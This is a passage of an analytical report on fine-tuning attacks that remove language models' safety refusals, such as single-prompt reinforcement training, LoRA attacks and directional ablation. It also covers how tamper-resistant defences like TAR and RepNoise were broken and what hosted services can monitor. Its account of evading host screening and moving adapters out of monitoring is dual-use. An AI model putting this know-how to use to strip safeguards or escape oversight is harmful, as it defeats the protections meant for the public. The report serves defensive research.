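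The effect spread well beyond disinformation. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answered 13% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench before training and 93% afterwards, with large increases across the benchmark's 44 categories. On StrongREJECT, another test, the attack's success rate rose from about zero to 46%, so the model's safeguards did not weaken equally on both tests.

A single prompt can do this partly because the model writes new answers to it in every round and the grader's scores turn them into new training data, so the model has no single answer to memorise. Some evidence suggests that the training also changes how a model judges requests. Russinovich and colleagues asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, and its mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 after training on the one prompt.

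Microsoft (2026) notes that developers commonly use GRPO to make models more helpful and better behaved. The attack uses the same procedure with a different reward. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI also used reinforcement training to reduce gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%.

### Compared with supervised training

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on five open models. Both used the same 64 prompts, but the supervised runs also used harmful answers written by an open model without safeguards. GPT-4o mini scored the results from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates on 300 instructions from the test set that Qi and colleagues built.

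| Model | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0% | 79.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 82.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 74.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.7% | 80.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.0% | 83.0% | 89.7% |

Reinforcement training scored 7 to 18 points higher than supervised training on every model. Some of the difference may be due to tone, because the supervised models often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, and a measure that counts only the top score penalises both. The preference method, DPO, did far worse than either. It averaged 42% on Llama-3-8B across this test and a second one, because the model tended to repeat the request instead of answering it.

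Feng and colleagues used much more data, 4,000 unsafe prompts, and gave both methods similar amounts of compute. Because the learning rate can decide how much damage supervised training does, they tried three rates on each model. The next table shows two of their three models. "Harmful" is the share of answers to StrongREJECT that a classifier judged unsafe, and "maths" is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

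| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Ministral-8B, harmful | Ministral-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 20.1% | 73.0% |
| Supervised, 10⁻⁶ | 30.0% | 87.6% | 69.0% | 74.2% |
| Supervised, 10⁻⁵ | 65.5% | 33.2% | 64.9% | 70.4% |
| Supervised, highest rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 70.9% | 43.2% |
| Reinforcement | 78.6% | 89.2% | 83.7% | 75.0% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training either left most refusals in place or badly damaged the model's mathematical ability, while reinforcement training removed most refusals with almost no loss of that ability. Feng and colleagues conclude that a serious attacker would prefer reinforcement training.

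That conclusion depends on a fairly long supervised run. Two epochs on 4,000 examples at a batch size of 16 take 500 updates, whereas Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama-2's refusals in six updates. A much shorter run might have done less damage. Zhan and colleagues' supervised attack on GPT-4 only slightly reduced its general ability. Liu and colleagues' results are also mixed. Supervised training reduced Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on three ordinary tasks from 78.3% to 66.1%, while reinforcement training raised it to 80.9%. On the two Qwen models, neither method changed accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

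Feng and colleagues also rewrote an existing test of hazardous knowledge to give the questions an openly malicious purpose. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.0% correctly before training, 52.1% after the best supervised run and 65.3% after reinforcement. Much of the rise from 15% presumably came from the model no longer refusing, since a refusal cannot be a correct answer. The gap between the two attacks is better evidence that reinforcement gives an attacker a more capable model.

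Reinforcement training took little compute in these experiments. Feng and colleagues needed 40 to 55 minutes per model on two H200s, Nvidia data-centre chips, and found that fewer than 100 training steps were enough to get past most safeguards. It still takes more expertise than supervised fine-tuning, because the attacker needs a grader that doesn't give high scores to worthless answers.

### What would carry over to a hosted job

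Feng et al., Liu et al. and Russinovich et al. all trained open models. None of them ran their attacks through a hosted endpoint, so their results do not show that the attacks would have worked on o4-mini.

Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model. OpenAI gives customers no setting to do this. Putting the penalty back lowered the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 96.9% to 94.1%, and subtracting it from the reward instead lowered the rate to 87.2%. Using the standard way of averaging the loss over an answer lowered it by one point. Preventing customers from changing the loss function would therefore probably not stop this attack.

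A strongly safety-trained reasoning model could be harder to break. When Liu and colleagues scored only Qwen3-8B's final answers, the attack succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 84.0% when they also scored its reasoning. The graders in OpenAI's main example score only the output, so an attack on o4-mini might resemble the weaker, answer-only attack. However, increasing the number of answers per prompt from 4 to 16 raised the success rate from 84.0% to 94.1%. If OpenAI's compute multiplier has a similar effect, a customer could make up some of the difference.

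The host protects itself mainly through inspection. OpenAI screens both the training and the test file when a job starts, and it tests the finished model in the 13 categories described earlier. A customer can pause a job and use the model as it stands, but OpenAI screens that snapshot for safety too. OpenAI also keeps the three checkpoints that score highest on the test file, which for an attacker would be the three most harmful versions according to the attacker's own grader.

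Screening the prompts should catch a file full of openly harmful requests. It is less certain to catch a handful of mild ones, which the single-prompt results suggest could be enough for an attack. If the prompts look mild, the host can still inspect the grader, whose purpose is harder to hide because it has to reward the behaviour the attacker wants.

The host can also inspect the model's answers before the job finishes, because OpenAI records the prompts, sampled answers and grader output at each validation step. Reinforcement works only on answers the model has produced, so a job that directly rewards harmful compliance will leave a record of compliant answers with high scores and refusals with low ones. A supervised fine-tuning file can spread its harm over many innocent-looking examples and leave no such record. An attacker might try to disguise both the prompts and the grader, and these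 experiments did not test whether a host would notice. The recorded answers might also show only mild violations while the model was losing its refusals on much more serious subjects, so the host would still need to test the finished model.

A host could also change the model before offering it. If the model gives nearly the same refusal every time, all the answers in a group receive nearly the same score and the model learns almost nothing from them. Feng and colleagues built a defence on this idea. A simple version only trained the model to be more certain of its answers to harmful prompts. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's rate on StrongREJECT after the attack was 42.5%, compared with 78.6% without it. Their full method reduced harmful scores by an average of 52.4% across three models and four reinforcement algorithms. A host, unlike the publisher of an open model, can update such a defence whenever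 a new attack appears.

### Who still offers reinforcement fine-tuning

OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. It lists no other model for reinforcement fine-tuning, so it has in effect discontinued the method.

Existing Microsoft customers can still train o4-mini until at least April 2027. The previews mentioned earlier cover two newer models, GPT-5 at Microsoft and Gemini 3.5 Flash at Google, so the closed models that customers can train by reward have become more capable even though OpenAI has withdrawn its own service.

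Feng and colleagues, in a paper for a November 2026 conference, also name Amazon Bedrock and Thinking Machines' Tinker as services that offer reinforcement fine-tuning. Tinker's customers train open models and can calculate the rewards in their own program, in which case Thinking Machines never receives the grader.

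## Tinker and the limit to LoRA updates

Tinker gives customers control of the training loop, which OpenAI, Microsoft and Google keep for themselves. A customer chooses the loss, the learning rate and the number of updates, and can download the trained weights. The main technical restriction is that Tinker trains only LoRA updates. This hardly hinders an attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals, though it could slow one who wants to teach the model a large body of new knowledge.

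### What the customer controls

The customer's program runs on an ordinary computer and directs the company's servers. Thinking Machines lists four main calls:

- `forward_backward` takes a batch of data and a loss function and computes the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses those gradients to update the model.
- `sample` generates text from the model in its current state.
- `save_state` stores the training state so that the customer can return to it.

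Tinker customers can choose a built-in loss function for supervised or reinforcement learning, or write their own. An attacker could therefore add a penalty that preserves the model's general ability, which OpenAI's API does not allow.

Customers can also sample from a model while it is still training. Since a few updates can remove most refusals, an attacker could test the model after each update and stop before further training damaged it.

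| Control | OpenAI's fine-tuning API | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | One of three methods | Built-in or written by the customer |
| Learning rate | Multiplier on an undisclosed rate | Customer sets it |
| Number of updates | Up to 50 epochs per job | Customer's program decides |
| Weights trained | Not stated | LoRA update; customer sets the rank |
| Saved versions | Last three epochs | Whenever the customer saves one |
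| Download of trained weights | No | Yes |

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists more than 20 models, ranging from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They include the company's own Inkling, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the largest, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Thinking Machines retired the Llama models in June. Two of the Qwen models are pretrained only, without chat or instruction tuning, so an attacker who starts from one should find few refusals to remove.

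Small jobs are cheap. The 250,000-token job that would have cost $6.25 on GPT-4o in 2024 would cost about 18 cents on gpt-oss-120b and $8 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, plus the cost of any sampling.

Customers choose the LoRA rank, which is 32 in an example in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook*. The company expected to add full-parameter training, according to early documentation, but the current version still excludes it. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a similar interface that supports LoRA but also offers full-weight sessions. Baseten, another host, offers a LoRA loop with nearly the same calls and lets customers download checkpoints.

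### Accounts, rules and monitoring

Anyone has been able to sign up for Tinker since Thinking Machines ended its waitlist on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*, 2025). Under the company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers must give accurate account information and confirm that they are not subject to sanctions. They may not use the service to promote violence or harm, or for anything else the company considers harmful. The company can suspend a customer immediately for breaking these rules.

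The terms allow the company to monitor customers, by software or by hand, but expressly do not oblige it to. They describe no routine screening of training data and no test that a model must pass before the customer can use or download it. The company may run checks it has not described, and it could screen every batch it trains on, since it receives them all. But its documented safeguards are much weaker than OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

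Thinking Machines has a separate policy for its own models, the *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the weights and any modified version, including copies that people run themselves. It forbids helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, attacking critical infrastructure, and removing a model's safeguards to do anything else the policy prohibits.

The terms allow customers to download weights for certain open models but exclude the company's own models unless it agrees otherwise. The exclusion hardly matters for Inkling, whose full weights are already public, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company could use the same clause to offer a closed model for training without letting customers download its weights.

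### What a rank limit restricts

Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It has

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

entries. At rank 8, LoRA trains a 4,096 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 4,096 matrix A, which together have

(4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536

entries, or 0.39% as many as W. For a square matrix with n rows, the share is 2r/n, so rank 32 would train about 1.6% as many.

The product BA has the same shape as W and normally changes every entry of W, but it cannot change them independently. Each row of BA is a weighted sum of the eight rows of A. At rank 1, A has only one row, so every row of BA is a multiple of it. For example, if B is a column containing 1 and 2, and A is the row (3, 4), then BA has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). No rank-1 update could add 1 to the top-left and bottom-right entries of a 2 × 2 matrix and leave the other two unchanged.

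An attacker limited to LoRA therefore has to reach the goal with a fairly simple change to each matrix. This appears to be enough to remove refusals.

### Llama 2-Chat 70B in 2023

Two years before Tinker, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to remove refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B, the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). They spent less than $200 on generating the training data and renting a single GPU.

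The researchers fitted the model on one GPU by storing its frozen weights with 8 bits each (quantization), which cut the memory requirement to about 70–80 gigabytes. They then ran supervised training on synthetic harmful instructions and answers.

The researchers wrote their own test, RefusalBench, because they found the existing AdvBench repetitive and short of questions about large-scale harm. Before training, Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 744 of RefusalBench's 783 main questions, or 95%. Afterwards it refused five, or 0.6%. It also refused five of the 520 requests in AdvBench, where the original model had refused nearly all of them. A further 103 questions covered copyright, a subject missing from the training data. With these included, the trained model's refusal rate was 1.9%, which implies that it refused about 12 of the copyright questions.

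These figures count refusals without grading the answers, though a person read all 886 RefusalBench answers to find refusals that the automatic search missed. The model also kept its general ability, with its score going from 62% to 63% on MMLU and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

Retraining soon became faster. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one GPU for under $2.50, and from the 8B version in five minutes for under 50 cents. The $2.50 is not directly comparable with the earlier $200, because it covers only GPU time and Volkov reused training data from earlier projects. He measured success on HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful prompts, and cautioned that the score counts attempts to answer, whatever their quality.

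Volkov also tested a method that trains 10 to 30 times fewer parameters than LoRA. It too removed refusals with little loss of general ability, so LoRA probably has more capacity than this attack needs.

Neither study ran a full-parameter attack for comparison. Qi and colleagues compared LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B and found that the two worked equally well with harmful examples. TamperBench has since tested open models against both kinds of attack.

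LoRA sometimes damages a model's safety more than full fine-tuning does. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the two methods on LLaVA, a family of models that answer questions about images, using training data that contained some harmful examples. The LoRA versions were consistently less safe and about equally helpful. When the researchers removed the harmful examples and retrained the models, the two methods gave similar results. The paper suggests that LoRA learns more readily from a small amount of harmful data, although differences in training settings might also have contributed.

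### When LoRA matches full-parameter training

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested how closely LoRA could match full-parameter training on ordinary tasks. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for each so that a poor choice would not distort the comparison. They measured the loss in supervised training on one dataset of general instructions and another of worked reasoning.

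LoRA did as well as full-parameter training on small and medium-sized datasets. At high ranks, its learning curve was almost the same throughout. At lower ranks, LoRA kept pace at first and then learned more slowly, with the slowdown starting sooner the lower the rank. The researchers attribute this to the small matrices running out of room for new information. They found no fixed floor on the loss, so too low a rank makes further learning less efficient but doesn't stop it.

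In a test on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and raising the rank did not close the gap. Both methods worked best with small batches, so a customer who controls the batch size can mostly avoid the problem.

LoRA's performance also depended on which matrices it trained. A language model has attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. Training only the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256 worked worse than training only the MLP matrices at rank 128, although both used about 250 million trainable parameters. A host could weaken LoRA by restricting it to attention matrices, but honest customers would also get worse results.

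In reinforcement learning on maths problems, LoRA matched full-parameter training even at rank 1. Each answer gives a policy-gradient update little information because the grader returns only a score. In one experiment, the model answered about 10,000 problems 32 times each. If each score provides one bit, the run supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 update to Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, more than enough to store those bits.

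By the same reasoning, limiting users to LoRA updates probably would not stop the previous section's reinforcement learning attacks on refusals, some of which used a single prompt. This is an inference, because the maths experiments did not measure safety.

Thinking Machines sells a LoRA-only service, so it benefits from the conclusion that LoRA is usually enough. But others can check the comparison fairly easily, because Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the results with public software.

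### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

The experiments by Lermen, Volkov and Qi and their colleagues are direct evidence that LoRA can remove refusals. They used older models, not the trillion-parameter models that Tinker now offers. But nothing in their results suggests that limiting users to LoRA would protect a model whose refusals full-parameter training could remove.

There is only indirect evidence that LoRA would hinder an attacker who wants to teach a model a large amount of dangerous material. Thinking Machines saw LoRA fall behind on ordinary instructions and reasoning, and dangerous technical material would presumably use up capacity in the same way.

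Two rules of thumb from the company's post give a rough idea of when this would happen. Neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and the text used to train language models carries about 1 bit per token. An update with P trainable parameters could then memorise about

2P tokens

before it ran out of room. The next table applies this to Llama-3.1-8B, assuming LoRA on all the matrices. The parameter counts for ranks 8 and 32 are scaled down from the company's figure for rank 256.

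| Rank | Trainable parameters | Tokens it could memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3 million | About 6 million |
| 8 | About 22 million | About 44 million |
| 32 | About 88 million | About 175 million |
| 256 | About 700 million | About 1.4 billion |

A hundred harmful examples of 500 tokens each contain 50,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of what a rank-1 LoRA could memorise. A specialist collection of a billion tokens would far exceed the capacity of rank 32 but might fit at rank 256. Whether LoRA's capacity limits an attacker on Tinker therefore depends on the highest rank the company accepts and the size of the model. Larger models have wider matrices, so the same rank gives them more trainable parameters.

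The estimate probably exaggerates how much capacity an attacker needs. Memorising a text word for word takes more information than learning what is useful in it, and the model already knows part of the material from pretraining. But the figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from very long training on artificial data, and a normal run may store less. A low limit on rank could plausibly slow someone trying to teach a model a whole technical field. It would be much less of an obstacle to someone with a few thousand specialised examples, or someone using rewards to improve a skill the model already has.

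A LoRA limit could become more useful if developers could build models that resist small updates. Lermen and colleagues suggested, as a modest goal for future research, guaranteeing that a model withstands malicious LoRA training up to a certain rank. A host could then forbid higher ranks. This would protect the model only if attackers had to use that host, so it would help little with a model that anyone can download and train elsewhere.

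### When the customer takes the adapter away

The trained matrices B and A form a LoRA adapter, a small file that works only with the model it was trained on. For a public model, the attacker can download the original weights W, download the adapter from Tinker, add BA to W, and run the result privately. Thinking Machines can then no longer monitor or withdraw the model, even by closing the attacker's account. An adapter trained on one of the Llama models that Tinker retired in June still works with every copy of that model.

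The attacker can also share the file. Volkov notes that an adapter for removing refusals takes up less than 100 megabytes and that anyone can add it to their own copy of Llama 3. The 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the adapter is less than a thousandth of its size. Anyone who gets the file can skip both the training and the search for harmful data.

A downloaded adapter for a closed model would be of little use on its own, because it contains only the change to the weights and the customer doesn't have the original weights, W, to add it to. A host could therefore let customers download such adapters and still control where the model runs. Refusing downloads would not give Thinking Machines that control over public models, because an attacker could train them elsewhere.

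The host still has some influence over very large models. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 35 gigabytes of GPU memory at 4 bits per weight. At the same rate, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters need at least 1,400 gigabytes, far more than the single GPU used in the 2023 attack could hold. An attacker without that much hardware would need to rely on companies to train and run the model. If they use Tinker for both, Thinking Machines can monitor the finished model. If they take the adapter to another inference provider, which Thinking Machines mentions as a reason to download weights, any monitoring is up to that provider.

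Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that users who have a model's weights can remove its safety training, so the company does not rely on refusals to keep its open models safe. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling adversarially to study this risk before release, and had outside organisations test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. The company says they found none that would meaningfully add to the real-world risk from existing open models.

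## Tamper-resistant open models when the attacker chooses the settings

In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, an attacker with harmful examples succeeded at almost any reasonable setting. Those models had no protection against retraining. Researchers have since tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which change a model before its release so that later training does not easily remove its safety behaviour. Most of these safeguards have failed, some because an attacker changed only one setting. These failures are the best evidence of what a host might gain by controlling the settings.

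### How TAR prepares a model for an attack

Ordinary safety training improves a model's behaviour at its current weights without accounting for later changes to them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks. Its main version is meant to keep Llama-3-8B-Instruct from using knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

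The developer first applies a simpler safeguard, which pushes the model's hidden states on dangerous text towards random values. TAR then repeats four steps 750 times:

1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 updates on text that an attacker might use.
2. Measure how much the attacked version has recovered. The tamper-resistance loss is low if it still makes poor predictions about dangerous text.
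3. Compute the gradient of that loss at the attacked weights.
4. Return to the weights from before the attack and apply that gradient to them, together with a second gradient that preserves general ability.

With θ for the model's weights, the update is

θ ← θ − η(λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂)

Here g₁ is the gradient from the attacked version, g₂ is the gradient that preserves ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative importance (4 and 1 for biology). An exact g₁ would have to account for how each of the 64 simulated updates depends on the starting weights. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift, θ' = θ + Δ, so any change in θ changes θ' by the same amount.

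The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for giving the attacker a high loss, the loss rose sharply in the first few updates and then fell quickly. They had more success rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible tokens. The simulated attacker then made little progress throughout the 64 updates.

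They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 updates long. The attacks differed in data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and some used LoRA or similar methods. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | Best other defence after attack, average |
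|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a model meant to be useful.

Tamirisa and colleagues also made a version of TAR to protect refusals, but it worked much less well. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR's strong results are therefore limited to blocking access to specialist knowledge, while most of the attacks in earlier sections only had to remove refusals.

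### Small changes that broke the defences

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR's biology version and RepNoise, an earlier defence for Llama-2-7B-Chat. RepNoise trains a model so that its hidden states on harmful questions resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

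The researchers first reran the original attacks with the training data shuffled differently. They ran three attacks on TAR five times each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's 71%. RepNoise failed in the same way. At two of the three learning rates its developers had used, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the same attack on an undefended Llama-2.

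If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, an attacker has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. A defence that usually works therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can easily retry.

Changing the learning-rate schedule made an attack on TAR more reliable. One of the original attacks used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, of 30 updates and then held the rate constant. Its results varied widely between runs. Qi and colleagues extended the warm-up to 100 updates and then lowered the rate gradually until the end of the run. This attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time and needed no more computation than the original.

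This happens because the first few updates to a TAR model produce enormous gradients. The researchers suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights damage the model before the attacker can recover anything. A longer warm-up makes the jumps smaller by raising the learning rate more slowly. At the tenth update, the rate is a third of its full value with a 30-update warm-up but a tenth with a 100-update one. TAR seems to rely on much the same early disruption that its designers tried to avoid by changing the loss.

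LoRA also largely defeated TAR when the other settings matched those of one of the full-parameter attacks. The TAR paper had already reported this, but in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, its headline figure was an average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. Such an average can hide a complete failure, because if 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 70%, the average would still be only about 28%.

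Even harmless training data could undo the defences. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model, using the longer warm-up, on biology text that its developers had wanted it to remember, and it regained most of its accuracy on the weapons questions. RepNoise lost much of its effect after training on 100 harmless examples. At the batch size they used, this took about 50 updates and less than half the computation of the original attack with 10,000 harmful examples. The harmless data did not contain the dangerous knowledge, so the defences must have hidden that knowledge without removing it.

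The researchers recovered some of the knowledge in the first public TAR model without retraining it. Its biology score rose from about 25% to above 45% when they put the questions in Llama-3's usual chat format and read the full answers, instead of comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D.

TAR also damaged the model more than its original tests had shown. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, fell from 74.4% to 4.8% in the second public version, which often answered basic biology questions with nonsense. On the 330 harmful instructions from 2023, its harmfulness rate rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, perhaps because TAR's training had weakened the model's original refusals.

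### How TAR's developers responded

In October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues announced in the project's code repository, *tamper-resistance*, that they had found contamination in the data meant to preserve the model's general ability, and they released a second version of the model. According to Qi and colleagues, the contamination consisted of biology-related examples. Qi and colleagues used the second version for most of their tests at the developers' request. Changing the question format no longer raised its score, but the fine-tuning attacks still worked.

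A later version of the TAR paper, which cites the durability study, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps", down from the 5,000 updates in the claim that Qi and colleagues examined. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's robustness varies against LoRA-type attacks and some unfamiliar learning rates. They think future work could easily fix these weaknesses, and they report that they could patch particular ones by targeting them in training.

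Developers can rely less on patching for an open model than for a hosted service, because they have to anticipate the attacker's settings before release.

### A wider search in 2026

Both original evaluations tried a limited set of configurations. *TamperBench* instead searches for the settings that do the most damage. It tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, with an automated search of 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in total.

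Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, on data ranging from ordinary examples to harmful ones in several languages or disguised formats. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs. For each pair, the researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This limit keeps attacks that ruin the model from counting as successes.

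At least one attack raised every model's harm score on StrongREJECT above 0.74 out of 1. The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened:

| Defence | How it tries to protect the model |
|---|---|
| ReFAT | Simulates the removal of refusals during training |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts the internal processing that leads to harmful answers |
| CRL | Extends circuit breakers by teaching the model to separate harmful and harmless representations |
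| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning |
| LAT | Trains against disturbances to the model's internal representations |

All five failed by this measure. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples written in the style of a known jailbreak prompt.

The search probably overstates what a customer of a hosted service could do, because it shows the most an attacker with the weights can achieve. A model's highest score is the best of up to 360 trials, some of which used access or settings that a host would not offer. The worst-case figure also does not show how many of the 40 settings worked. A defence that failed against one unusual learning rate would get the same worst-case score as one that failed against every setting, but a host could make good use of the first.

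*TamperBench* also cites a review of earlier work. The review found that defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of updates, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

### Attacks that skip training

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried two attacks that involve no training, so no choice of training settings could have stopped them. The first, directional ablation, edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations along a direction associated with refusal. The second, prefilling, starts the model's answer with a few compliant words and lets the model continue.

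They trained their own hardened versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with TAR's refusal method and one with SEAM. SEAM tries to make an attack ruin the model by training it so that the gradients from harmful and ordinary examples point in nearly opposite directions. An update that improves harmful answers then makes ordinary answers worse. This works only if the attacker trains the model.

The researchers tried 96 edits, covering 32 layers at three strengths each, and counted a request as answered if any edit produced a harmful answer. They also measured how often a single edit, chosen in advance using other requests, succeeded.

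| Test | Defence | No attack | One chosen edit | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

The paper gives two different figures for TAR in each of two rows of the table, and the HarmBench figures are so far apart that neither is reliable. The rest of the table still shows a clear difference between the defences. A single well-chosen edit defeated SEAM on two of the three tests. Against TAR, a single edit added between 1 and 26 points, and much of the reported success came from giving the attacker 96 chances at each request.

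Prefilling alone added fewer than ten points in every case. Kuo and colleagues also added simulated ablation to the defensive training. This lowered the success rates of ablation, prefilling and the two combined by 10–20%, so most of the weakness remained.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

TAR, RepNoise and SEAM all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead describes removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. Models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 updates on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. The filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

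This kind of protection should depend much less on the attacker's settings. A longer warm-up helped the attacker against TAR because the knowledge was still in the weights. If the model never learned the knowledge, no schedule can recover it, and the attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable text and many more updates.

A model pretrained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering also does not preserve refusals on subjects that remain in the data, and a developer cannot apply it to a finished model without repeating the pretraining.

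An attacker could also afford to train for longer than the researchers did. At the price Tinker charges for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, 300 million tokens would cost about $216. Finding that much useful text may be harder than paying for the training. A hosted service could make the attack harder still by screening the data or limiting the rank of LoRA updates. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a rank-32 update to an 8-billion-parameter model could memorise about 175 million tokens, fewer than this test used.

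### Whether a host could keep the benefit

A defence for open weights has to hold at every setting an attacker might choose, while a defence on a hosted service has to hold only at the settings the host allows. Let h(s, d) be the harmfulness of the model after training at settings s on data d, and let S be the settings that the host allows. Then, for the same possible data,

maximum of h over S ≤ maximum of h over all settings

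Restricting the settings therefore cannot make the worst case worse. But it may not improve the worst case if a setting in S already breaks the defence, or if the attacker can break it through the data alone.

| What broke the defence | Who controls it in a hosted job | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Longer warm-up (TAR) | Host | Use a schedule that TAR withstands |
| LoRA (TAR) | Host | Train all the weights |
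| High learning rate (RepNoise) | Host, or customer through a multiplier | Set a maximum |
| Repeated runs (both) | Customer | Limit repeated jobs |
| Harmless data (both) | Customer | Little, since screening would find nothing harmful |
| Directional ablation (SEAM, and TAR to a lesser extent) | Host | Keep the weights |

The settings that defeated TAR are common, so the first two rows are less promising than they look. Warm-up is a standard way to stabilise training, and Microsoft and Thinking Machines both use LoRA for their customers' jobs. Either could remove TAR's protection. To keep it, a host would have to store a full copy of the model for every customer and use a schedule that makes training less stable, perhaps for honest customers too.

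RepNoise suits a host slightly better, because its developers had already warned that high learning rates could break it, and a host could set a maximum. The limit that Google introduced for Gemini in 2025 was a minimum, which would push customers towards higher rates. But RepNoise also failed at moderate learning rates, both with a new data order and with harmless data, so a maximum would remove only one of its weaknesses.

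The repeated runs by Qi and colleagues come closest to testing fixed settings. They kept the data and every hyperparameter the same and changed only the random order of the examples, much as a customer could by resubmitting the same file with a different seed. TAR resisted the attack in some runs and failed in others. On this evidence, a host that fixed the settings would make an attack less predictable and force some attackers to submit several jobs. That still helps, because each job gives the host another chance to notice the attacker and test the model.

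None of these studies ran a hardened model through a hosted fine-tuning service, so the claim that fixed settings would preserve a defence is an inference. Qi and colleagues say that their lessons may apply to closed models but that they did not test this. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, treat hosted fine-tuning as an easier case for their defence, but they did not test it on a hosted service either.

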